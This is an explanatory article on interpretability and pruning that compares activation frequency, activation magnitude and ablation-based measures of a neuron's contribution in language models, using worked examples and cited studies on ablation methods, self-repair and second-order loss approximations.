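# Activation frequency and activation magnitude as measures of a neuron's contribution

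## Neurons, their activations, and how frequency and magnitude are measured

A neuron in an artificial neural network is a hidden unit of a layer that takes in many numbers and outputs one, its activation. A current language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and anyone who wants to understand such a model or make it smaller has to decide which of them matter. Two measures serve as shortcuts. Activation frequency is the share of inputs on which a neuron is active, and activation magnitude is how large its activation is. The two can rank neurons in opposite orders, since one neuron may be weakly active on every second word and another strongly active on one word in two hundred. Which measure, if either, shows how much a neuron contributes to what the model does?

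### What a neuron computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: attention, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP block (or feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and takes a neuron's activation to be its value after the block's nonlinearity. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more broadly, for any single dimension of any component's output. But only a unit behind a nonlinearity has anything like an "off" state, so it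 makes little sense to ask how often other units are on.

The neuron first forms a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, x, using a vector of learned input weights w and a learned constant b. It then passes the sum through the nonlinearity. The original transformer used ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

a = max(0, w · x + b)

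Finally the model multiplies the activation a by the neuron's output vector v, a fixed list of outgoing weights, and adds the product to the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the whole block as a sum of such products. With n neurons, and leaving constants aside:

new state = old state + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

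Training fixes the output vectors, so only the activations change from one token to the next. The smaller GPT-2 model in that study has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or about 37,000 potential additions per token, and Geva and colleagues note that only a few of these have a high weight on any one token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat a neuron as a vector that pushes the model in one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the context. When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative, its activation is zero and it doesn't change the residual stream.

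Most recent models use a different kind of neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several "gated" blocks, in which each neuron forms two weighted sums and multiplies them. The variant that caught on is SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built with it. For a single neuron with gate weights g and input weights u, and without constants, the formula is:

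a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish (also called SiLU) behaves much like ReLU when z is far from zero, staying close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. In between, it dips slightly below zero. If the gate sum is 4, for example, Swish gives about 3.93, so an input sum of 2 produces an activation of 7.9 and an input sum of −2 produces −7.9. If the gate sum is −1, Swish gives −0.27, and the same two input sums produce −0.54 and +0.54. If the gate sum is −6, the activations are about −0.03 and +0.03, which are tiny but not zero.

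A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, and it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron therefore adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" through negative activations, by subtracting its output vector. It does this both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as two "poles" to be judged separately. Activations also have no upper limit on their size, because the gate stays roughly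 linear for large positive sums. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls this property an open tail.

### Counting how often a neuron is active

A neuron's activation frequency is the share of inputs, or of tokens in a language model, on which the absolute value of its activation exceeds a stated threshold. An activation of −7.9 therefore counts the same as one of +7.9.

For ReLU neurons, the obvious activation threshold is zero. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of ReLU models with up to 66 billion parameters, and counted a neuron as activated whenever its value was not zero. On more than 20 million tokens of varied text, over 70 percent of the neurons in some layers of the largest model were "dead", meaning that they never activated. *Network Trimming* (2016) had earlier defined a related measure for image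 networks, the average percentage of zeros, which is one minus the activation frequency. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the fraction of activations above zero in models that use GELU, a nonlinearity whose output can also be negative. They called this fraction "activation sparsity", although a higher value means a less sparse neuron.

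Counting only positive values was natural when ReLU was the norm, but it is harder to defend for smooth nonlinearities. In an experiment in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), setting only the negative weighted sums to zero in a small group of neurons sharply worsened a language model's performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside that group left its performance largely unchanged.

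In a gated model, a threshold of zero would make nearly every neuron active on nearly every token. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the hidden states of such models as full of near-zero values with no strict zeros, so researchers have to choose a cutoff below which a neuron counts as inactive. The cutoff can be a fixed number. The paper instead ranks a layer's activations by magnitude for each token, keeps the largest until they add up to a chosen fraction of the total, and counts the rest as inactive. Under this rule, whether a neuron is active depends partly on the other activations in its layer for that token.

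Cammarata mentions two further conventions, a percentile of the neuron's own activations and a fraction of its strongest activation. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's high-activation range as above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If "active" meant falling in that range, every neuron would be active on about 6 percent of tokens, so percentiles can't be used to compare how often different neurons fire. They are better suited to identifying which of a single neuron's activations matter.

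### Measuring how strongly

"Magnitude" covers several statistics, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

Conditional magnitude is the average size of the activation over only the inputs on which the neuron is active. Mean size is the same average over all inputs, including those on which the neuron is inactive. Mean square is the average of the squared activation over all inputs, and its square root, the root mean square, is on the same scale as the activations. Peak activation is the largest size the neuron reaches on the dataset. Variance is the mean square minus the square of the signed mean, and it measures how much the activation varies around its mean. The signed mean can differ from the mean size. For example, a gated neuron that outputs +3 on half its inputs and −3 on the other half has a signed mean of 0 and a mean size of 3.

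Mean activation magnitude is popular because it seems to reflect both how strongly and how often a neuron activates. *GLASS* (2025), a method for skipping neurons at run time, uses a version of it as an importance score. It first divides each token's activations by the norm of the layer's activation vector to make tokens and layers comparable.

Mean size does combine the two, in a very simple way. Take N inputs, and let f be the activation frequency and m the conditional magnitude. The neuron is active on f × N inputs, and the sizes on those inputs add up to f × N × m. If the inactive values are all zero they add nothing, and dividing by N gives

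mean size = f × m

A gated neuron's inactive values, those below the threshold, are small but not zero, so they add a remainder of (1 − f) times their average size to the total. This remainder cannot exceed the threshold, but it may be most of the total for a neuron that rarely crosses the threshold.

The mean square also depends on a neuron's frequency and strength, but it gives more weight to strength. If a neuron with frequency f always fires at the same strength m, its mean square is f × m², compared with f × m for its mean size. Doubling the frequency therefore doubles the mean square, while doubling the strength quadruples it. If the strength varies around an average of m, the spread among the active values makes the mean square larger than f × m².

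### Three neurons with the same mean

Three invented neurons illustrate how these measures differ. Each has an output vector of length 1, so the size of its activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. A researcher records all three on the same 10,000 tokens and counts a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero. Neuron A fires on 5,000 tokens, always at 0.2, neuron B fires on 50 tokens, always at 20, and neuron C fires on every token at 0.1.

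| Measure | A | B | C | Order, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency | 50% | 0.5% | 100% | C, A, B |
| Conditional magnitude | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | B, A, C |
| Peak activation | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 | B, A, C |
| Mean size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | all equal |
| Mean square | 0.02 | 2 | 0.01 | B, A, C |
| Root mean square | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.10 | B, A, C |
| Variance | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0 | B, A, C |

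Ranking the neurons by frequency gives the reverse of the order that most of the magnitude measures give. Mean size does not distinguish them, because it is 0.1 for all three (0.5 × 0.2 for A, 0.005 × 20 for B and 1 × 0.1 for C). B's mean square is a hundred times A's and two hundred times C's. C's variance is zero because it adds the same short vector to every token.

Real neurons fire at varying strengths, so their peak and conditional magnitudes differ, and their rankings are seldom this clear. But they do show a similar contrast in shape. Gurnee and colleagues measured the weighted sums that go into each neuron's nonlinearity over 100 million tokens. In one GPT-2 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had close counterparts in copies of the model trained from other random starting points. The sums for these neurons were usually negative, which left the neurons close to off, but were occasionally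 very large and positive, as in B's pattern. The sums for the other neurons mostly followed something like a bell curve.

The equal output vectors are also a simplification. Their lengths differ in a trained model, so an activation of 5 on a short vector may change the residual stream less than an activation of 1 on a long one. Geva and colleagues therefore identified the dominant neurons on a token by multiplying activation size by output vector length. *NEAT* (2025), a method for finding the neurons behind a given concept, includes activation size, vector length and their product as separate baselines.

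### Why researchers want a cheap measure

A more direct way to learn what a neuron contributes is to ablate it, which means replacing its activation with another value, such as zero, and seeing how the model's output changes. But this takes a separate run for each neuron. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, or 442,368 in total. Ablating them one at a time on a modest sample of 10,000 tokens means putting more than 4 billion tokens through the model. A single pass over the same sample, however, gives every statistic in the table for all the neurons.

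Intervening on every neuron individually is possible, within limits. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down and asked the model who it was, which took 1.9 million replies for one three-word question. Larger models require more interventions. The largest Gemma 3 model has roughly 1.3 million neurons, judging by *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reports that the model needs about 286,000 neurons, or 21.5 percent of its total, on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Neurons also work in groups, and Qwen3-8B has almost 98 billion pairs of neurons. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the groups that matter by ablating every combination is computationally intractable.

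Researchers first rank neurons by a score that is easy to compute, then study only the neurons it selects. Sajjad and colleagues describe some who choose neurons to inspect by high or low variance, or by excluding dead neurons. They also describe others who infer what a neuron responds to by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. This second method leaves out weak activations. Developers can also use a score to choose which neurons to retrain. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) selects neurons for safety tuning by the product of activation size and output-vector length, on the grounds that activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it influences later computation.

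A wrong ranking does the most direct harm when it is used to decide which neurons to remove. *Network Trimming* found 631 neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, that output zero more than 90 percent of the time, and reasoned that a neuron whose outputs are mostly zero contributes very little to the final result. Neuron B outputs zero 99.5 percent of the time, so a rule that removes the neurons with the most zeros would remove it first of the three. A rule based on mean square would keep B and remove C.

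## What a neuron's contribution is and how ablation measures it

Neither frequency nor magnitude directly shows whether a model can do without neuron B or neuron C. To find out, a researcher ablates the neuron, and the resulting change in the model's output is the neuron's contribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write it as a gap:

contribution = L(ablated model) − L(intact model)

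Here L is the average loss over some set of inputs, so a positive contribution means the model predicts worse without the neuron. The researcher must choose which inputs to average over, which value to substitute for the neuron's activation, and how to measure the output. Any of these choices can change the ranking of neurons.

### Average, conditional and slice contributions

A neuron's average contribution is the effect of ablating it, averaged over all inputs. Its conditional contribution is the average over only the inputs on which it is active. Its slice contribution is the average over one kind of input, such as one class of images or one task.

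Frequency links the first two. If the replacement value is zero and the neuron's inactive value is also zero, ablation changes nothing where the neuron is inactive. With f again standing for activation frequency,

average contribution = f × conditional contribution

In a language model this is only approximate, because attention can carry the change forward to predictions for later tokens, where the neuron may be inactive.

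Suppose that, in a dataset of 10,000 tokens, ablating neuron A raises the loss by 0.03 on each of the 5,000 tokens where it fires, and ablating neuron B raises it by 2 on each of the 50 tokens where it fires. Averaged over all 10,000 tokens, A's contribution is 0.015 and B's is 0.01, so A ranks higher. Their conditional contributions are 0.03 and 2, so by that measure B's is about 67 times larger. Suppose also that a slice of 500 tokens of legal text contains all 50 of B's tokens, and that A is active on half of the slice. A's average contribution on the slice is still 0.015, while B's is 0.2 on the slice and 0 on the other 9,500 tokens.

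In real models, a neuron's contribution can be specific to one prediction. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. On 1,000 boards where two cells each had only one possible digit left, the researchers ablated the neuron or neurons associated with the cell the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the other cell on the same board rose by 0.66.

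Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a similar concentration in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 459,000 neurons. The model judged short statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. When the researchers gave one neuron in layer 18 its activation from the partner statement, the model's overall preference for the right answers fell by 52.7 percent. This swap is harsher than removal because the neuron then pushes towards the wrong answer, but even so, few neurons could have such an effect. This neuron might still have a small average contribution on ordinary text, which seldom requires judging whether a statement is true.

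Groups of neurons can also be specific to a domain. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons selected for a language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 percent but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent.

But even a single task may be too broad to average over. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored every MLP neuron in five models on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks and kept the top 10 percent for each example. The neurons kept on at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 percent of those kept for any one example. Ablating these shared neurons still damaged performance on their own task far more than ablating the shared neurons from other tasks did. But most neurons that scored highly on one example did not do so consistently across the task, so a task average would understate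 their contribution to that example.

### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson compare several ways of replacing an activation, four of which need no special knowledge of the task:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero on every input.
- Mean ablation first records the neuron's activations over a dataset, then puts their average in on every input.
- Resample ablation gives the neuron, on each input, the activation it had on another input drawn at random.
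- Optimal ablation puts in the single constant that leaves the model with the lowest loss. Li and Janson search for it by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step with gradient descent.

Neuron C outputs 0.1 on every token, so zero ablation can affect the loss when the other methods do not. Zero ablation removes the vector 0.1v from every token, which raises the loss if later layers rely on that vector. Mean ablation and resampling have no effect, because the mean and every activation that could be sampled are also 0.1. Optimal ablation can do no worse than mean ablation, so it does not raise the loss either.

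Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The model may depend on the vector that C adds, yet C carries no information about the input, and a bias (a learned constant added to the layer's output) could supply the same vector. Deleting C and adding 0.1v to the bias leaves the model's performance unchanged, while deleting C alone has the effect that zero ablation measures. The difference matters more for neurons with very large constant activations.

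For A and B, the methods differ in how many tokens they alter and by how much they change the activation.

| Neuron | Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tokens changed | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A | Mean squared change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | Tokens changed | 0.5% | 100% | about 1% |
| B | Mean squared change | 2 | 1.99 | 3.98 |
| C | Tokens changed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
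| C | Mean squared change | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The mean squared change in a neuron's activation is its mean square under zero ablation and its variance under mean ablation. Under resampling it is twice the variance, because the old and new values are independent. Mean ablation also changes B's activation by 0.1 on each of the 9,950 tokens where B was inactive. The formula that links average and conditional contribution therefore fails under mean ablation, and a study limited to B's active tokens misses these small changes.

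Mean ablation can also mislead if the mean is computed over the wrong tokens. Suppose a researcher wants B's conditional contribution and computes the mean over only the 50 tokens where B fires. That mean is 20, which is B's activation on all of them, so the ablation changes nothing and B seems useless. With the mean over all 10,000 tokens, which is 0.1, the ablation removes nearly the whole activation. A neuron will also seem useless on any other slice of the data where its activation is nearly constant, if the mean is computed over that slice.

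Li and Janson base their case for optimal ablation on two ways that replacing an activation can harm a model's performance. The first, deletion, removes the information that the activation carried about the input, and only this harm counts as part of the neuron's contribution. The second, which they call spoofing, happens when the new value disrupts later layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by being inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

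All four methods delete the information completely, because the new value doesn't depend on the current input. They differ in how much spoofing they add, and optimal ablation adds the least. The loss under resampling is an average of the losses from using each possible replacement value as a constant, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest loss of all, so its loss is no higher than that of the other methods. Since all four remove the same information, any extra loss under the others must come from spoofing.

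Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and has to supply the other. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 percent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that under resampling. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing. The components were whole MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), so the percentages may not hold for single neurons. Optimal ablation also needs a separate search for each component, so it takes a lot of computation for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

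Ahmad and colleagues argue that the standard methods do not even remove a fixed amount of signal. Take an invented neuron that outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The neutral value, which favours neither answer, is 2. Setting the activation to 0 on the true statement pushes it past the neutral value and past the value for the false statement as well. On the false statement, the same zero moves the activation further from the "true" value, which strengthens the signal for the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose:

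dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's activation on the statement, a′ its activation on the partner, m the midpoint between them and v the replacement. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. The mean over a balanced dataset is near the neutral value on average but can be far from it for individual pairs. Calculating the dose requires paired inputs, so it suits a slice contribution better than an average over ordinary text.

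Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tried another constant, the neuron's most common activation, which they call its peak (different from the peak activation defined earlier). They replaced the activations of a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, whose next-token accuracy was 60.1 percent when intact. Accuracy fell to 51.3 percent with the most common value, 49.7 with the mean, and 48.0 with zero. With activations taken from random or generated text, it fell to between 18 and 27 percent. These units lack the kind of nonlinearity that MLP neurons have, and most of their activations centre on zero, which helps explain why the three constants gave such similar results. For a rarely active neuron like B, the most common value is zero, so this method would be the same as zero ablation.

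### Measuring the change in output

Loss, accuracy and KL divergence respond to different changes. In a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If ablation lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41, but accuracy stays the same because the correct token is still the most probable. If there are only two options and the probability of the correct one drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the model now gets the answer wrong.

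KL divergence compares all the output probabilities before and after. With p(t) for the intact model's probability of token t and q(t) for the ablated model's, it is

KL = sum over t of p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Suppose the intact model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct token and 0.3 and 0.2 to two wrong ones, and ablation swaps the probabilities of the wrong ones. Loss and accuracy don't change, but the KL divergence is 0.04. KL divergence measures how much the output changed, but because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether the model got better or worse.

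Ablating a neuron can raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others, and these changes can cancel in an average. If ablation raises the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, the neuron's average contribution by loss is zero, although it strongly affects every prediction. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published by Anthropic's interpretability team, defines a component's "effectiveness" as the size of its effect on the output, which the paper estimates with an approximation to KL divergence. It defines "helpfulness" as the average change in loss from removing the component.

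Turner and colleagues applied the distinction to weights, the strengths of connections between parts of a one-layer transformer. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight could only do harm. A single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to determine whether it helped or hurt overall. The most influential weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those with moderate influence were a mix of helpful and harmful. The experiment did not test neurons, but if they follow the same pattern, size and benefit will agree for the most influential neurons and differ for many of the rest.

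Different measures of an ablation's effect sometimes agree. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared neurons that recur across separately trained copies of a model with neurons that don't. Ablating all the recurring neurons in a layer increased both loss and KL divergence more than ablating non-recurring neurons did.

Accuracy and loss can also rank ablation methods differently. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90 percent of the attention units in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words. Zero ablation preserved the most accuracy, at 11.2 percent, compared with 7.6 percent when they replaced activations with ones from random tokens. Random-token replacement gave a lower loss, 11.3 compared with 13.0 for zero ablation, though both methods nearly ruined the model.

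Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a similar conflict when comparing two scores for choosing which attention heads to remove. In a 7-billion-parameter model, using one score left accuracy 20.5 points lower than using the other, but it also left the loss on the model's written reasoning 0.35 lower. The comparison used only three random samples of calibration data, and the 95 percent interval for the accuracy gap ran from −7.4 to 38.4 points.

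### Compensation by later layers

When a researcher ablates a neuron, every later layer receives a changed residual stream and may respond to it. Ablation therefore measures the neuron's total effect, which includes all these responses. The neuron's direct effect is how its output vector changes the final prediction when everything else stays fixed. The total effect can be much smaller than the direct effect.

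McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated this in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's preferred token. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of what the ablation had removed from the logit. Some of this came from later attention layers promoting the token more strongly, and the rest from late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the token, suppressing it less. The model was trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training), so dropout does not explain this robustness.

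Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text and found that the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They attributed possibly 30 percent of the compensation to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Removing a component usually shortens the stream's vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever is left. For one head chosen as an illustration, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation shortened the vector in 100 percent of cases, mean ablation in 98.8 percent and resampling in 90.7 percent.

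Backups can make a component look unimportant even when the behaviour depends on it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, return to the task of supplying the missing name. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute much of the preference for the correct name, but removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so frequency, magnitude and single ablation could not distinguish the two.

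Larger models may compensate less. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the same task, removing enough attention heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the correct name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the name the model is about to predict, and that can suppress it less when the signal weakens. These heads held back about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. Ablating the same amount of direct support can therefore show no contribution in one model and a clear contribution in another.

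Most of this evidence concerns heads and layers. Ahmad and colleagues included individual neurons and conclude that the compensation is already present before any ablation. They selected units whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and measured how each unit's effect on the verdict changed as they weakened the main signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Fifty-two of those worked against the signal, and their opposition faded as the signal did. On this account, the compensation comes from the weakening of existing opposition rather than from a repair mechanism that ablation activates.

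### Single-neuron effects do not add up

If contributions were additive, a researcher could ablate neurons one at a time and predict the effect of removing any group. Mishra tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 250,880 neurons, using the loss on the model's written reasoning about maths problems. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effect of ablating the whole group had a median size of 0.105 times the sum of the individual effects. In 90 percent of the groups, the group effect and the sum had opposite signs.

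The individual effects were also too small to measure reliably. Their median size was 0.000024, while a sham change no bigger than rounding error shifted the loss by about 0.0001. Mishra split the calibration data in half, ranked neurons or groups on each half, and scored how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In the figures below, G is the number of neurons ablated together.

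| G | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra attributes the mismatch between group and individual effects to cancellation between neurons with opposing effects. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the rankings are unstable. Mishra scored neurons using attribution patching, which estimates an ablation's effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. These estimates failed the study's own check against true ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The summed individual effects were also negative in all 50 groups, which would imply that the neurons in almost any group of a hundred are, on balance, individually harmful. A small estimation error with a consistent sign could produce the same pattern when summed over a hundred neurons.

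The result also concerns average contributions. A neuron that fires on 0.5 percent of tokens and changes the loss by 0.005 on each of them has an average contribution of 0.000025, well under the measurement floor, although its conditional contribution is fifty times the floor. The large effects of the Sudoku neurons and the true-or-false neuron in Llama were easy to detect because the researchers measured them on the inputs where those neurons mattered.

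### Testing frequency and magnitude against ablation

These problems affect any test of how well frequency or magnitude predicts contribution. Frequency is a factor in average contribution, so arithmetic guarantees some agreement between them, but frequency loses this advantage when the target is conditional contribution. Zero ablation changes the residual stream by an amount that depends on the neuron's mean squared activation, while for mean ablation the amount depends on the variance. A magnitude score that counts neuron C's constant output may therefore predict the effects of zero ablation well and those of mean ablation badly, even though the model is the same.

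Noise, on the other hand, limits how much agreement a test can show. Even a score that matched neurons' true effects perfectly would correlate with a noisy measurement only up to about the square root of that measurement's reliability. (This rule is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rankings.) In Mishra's data, the reliability for single neurons is 0.059, so the maximum correlation is about 0.24. For groups of 100, the maximum is about 0.88. A correlation of 0.2 between frequency and single-neuron ablation could therefore mean that frequency is a poor guide, or that it is an excellent one and the ablation scores are noisy. Readers can tell which if the study reports the reliability of its ablation scores.

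Compensation causes a different kind of error, which more data does not remove. If another part of the network can take over for a strongly active neuron, ablating that neuron will have little effect, and the result will look like evidence against magnitude as a measure of contribution. Researchers can check for compensation by holding later layers at their original outputs, which isolates the neuron's direct effect, or by ablating the suspected backup as well.

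Researchers can avoid much of the noise by ablating the top-scoring neurons together and comparing the damage with that from random groups of the same size. In Mishra's model, removing the 1 percent of neurons with the highest importance scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085, even though the ranking of individual neurons was close to chance. A score can therefore identify a group of neurons that matters without showing which of them are responsible for the effect.

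## The argument that rare strong activations and frequent weak ones differ in importance

Neuron A is active on half of all tokens at a strength of 0.2, and neuron B on one token in 200 at a strength of 20. Researchers who would rather lose A than B usually assume that strong activations do more than their share of the work. Tigges and colleagues summarise their findings on a Qwen model this way: "the stronger a firing, the more the model depends on it". The reasoning behind this view has three steps:

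1. Two neurons can have the same mean activation and very different distributions of activations.
2. The effect of an activation need not grow in proportion to its size.
3. So the same total activity can have different effects, depending on whether it comes in many small amounts or a few large ones.

The claim about means is correct, since A and B both average 0.1. Multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector puts different neurons on a common scale. That length is 1 for both A and B, so their activations can be compared directly. Whether the two neurons differ in importance then depends on how the effect of an activation grows with its size.

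### Three response curves

Suppose the effect of ablating a neuron on a token depends only on the size of the activation removed. The table shows the total effect over the 10,000 tokens for three ways the effect could depend on that size.

| Response | Effect of removing an activation a | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | a² | 200 | 20,000 |
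| Threshold at 1 | 1 if a is above 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the response is linear, A's 5,000 small activations and B's 50 large ones have the same total effect, and mean activation would be enough to compare them. If the response is quadratic, B has 100 times A's effect. If there is no response to activations below a threshold of 1, removing A has no effect.

We can just as easily draw a curve that favours A. If the effect grows in proportion to the activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, A's total effect is 1,000 and B's is 50. In general, when two neurons have the same mean activation, a curve that steepens favours the one with a few large activations, and a curve that flattens favours the one with many small activations. So the argument is valid, but to establish that strong activations matter more, it also needs a reason to expect a steepening curve.

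### Why the quadratic response is the natural starting point

Calculus supplies such a reason. On one input, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation (how fast the loss changes as the activation rises) and h the curvature (how fast the slope itself changes). Zero ablation moves the activation from a to 0. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives

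change in loss ≈ −g × a + ½ × h × a²

The average of this over all inputs is the neuron's average contribution. For small activations the first term looks as though it should dominate, but training removes it from the average. Imagine lengthening the neuron's output vector by one percent. The model adds the activation times the vector to the residual stream, so this has the same effect as raising all the neuron's activations by one percent, and the average loss changes by about 0.01 × average(g × a). If that average were positive, shortening the vector would lower the loss, and if it were negative, lengthening the vector would. At a stationary point of training the slope of the average loss is zero for every weight, so neither can help, and the average of g × a must be zero. What remains is

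average contribution ≈ ½ × average(h × a²)

If the curvature is the same everywhere, this equals the quadratic response in the table, which is h/2 times the mean square, or 0.01h for neuron A and h for neuron B.

The reasoning goes back to *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), in which Le Cun, Denker and Solla used it to decide which weights to delete from a network. They expanded the loss in the same way, with three simplifications. They assumed that training had converged, so the slope for each weight was zero. They dropped all terms beyond the second order, and they ignored interactions between weights, so the damage from deleting several was the sum of the separate damages. The "saliency" of a weight u is then h × u² / 2, the same expression with a weight in place of an activation.

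Le Cun and colleagues offered this formula as an improvement on the rule that small weights matter least. In a digit recogniser with 2,578 free parameters, deleting parameters by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by size. The formula multiplies the squared size by the curvature, and the curvature made a large difference in this network. This makes it hard to use the derivation to justify ranking by magnitude alone.

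Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, applied the expansion to whole units of an image network. They attached a multiplier to each unit's activations, equal to 1 in the intact network and 0 after removal, and assumed that the slope for this multiplier averages to zero. This is the output-vector argument in another form, because scaling the activations and scaling the outgoing weights do the same thing. In practice, including the first-order term made their pruning worse. They also replaced the curvature, which is expensive to compute, with the square of the slope. For a single neuron their score is

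½ × average((g × a)²)

The replacement is exact if the model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of the data. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) rejects the replacement as too inaccurate for estimating the second-order change in loss, and shows how to calculate the second derivatives directly.

### When the first-order term survives

The derivation assumes that training has reached a stationary point. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), which presents a method for pruning language models, starts from the same assumption but notes that the first-order term may not vanish in practice and adds corrections for it.

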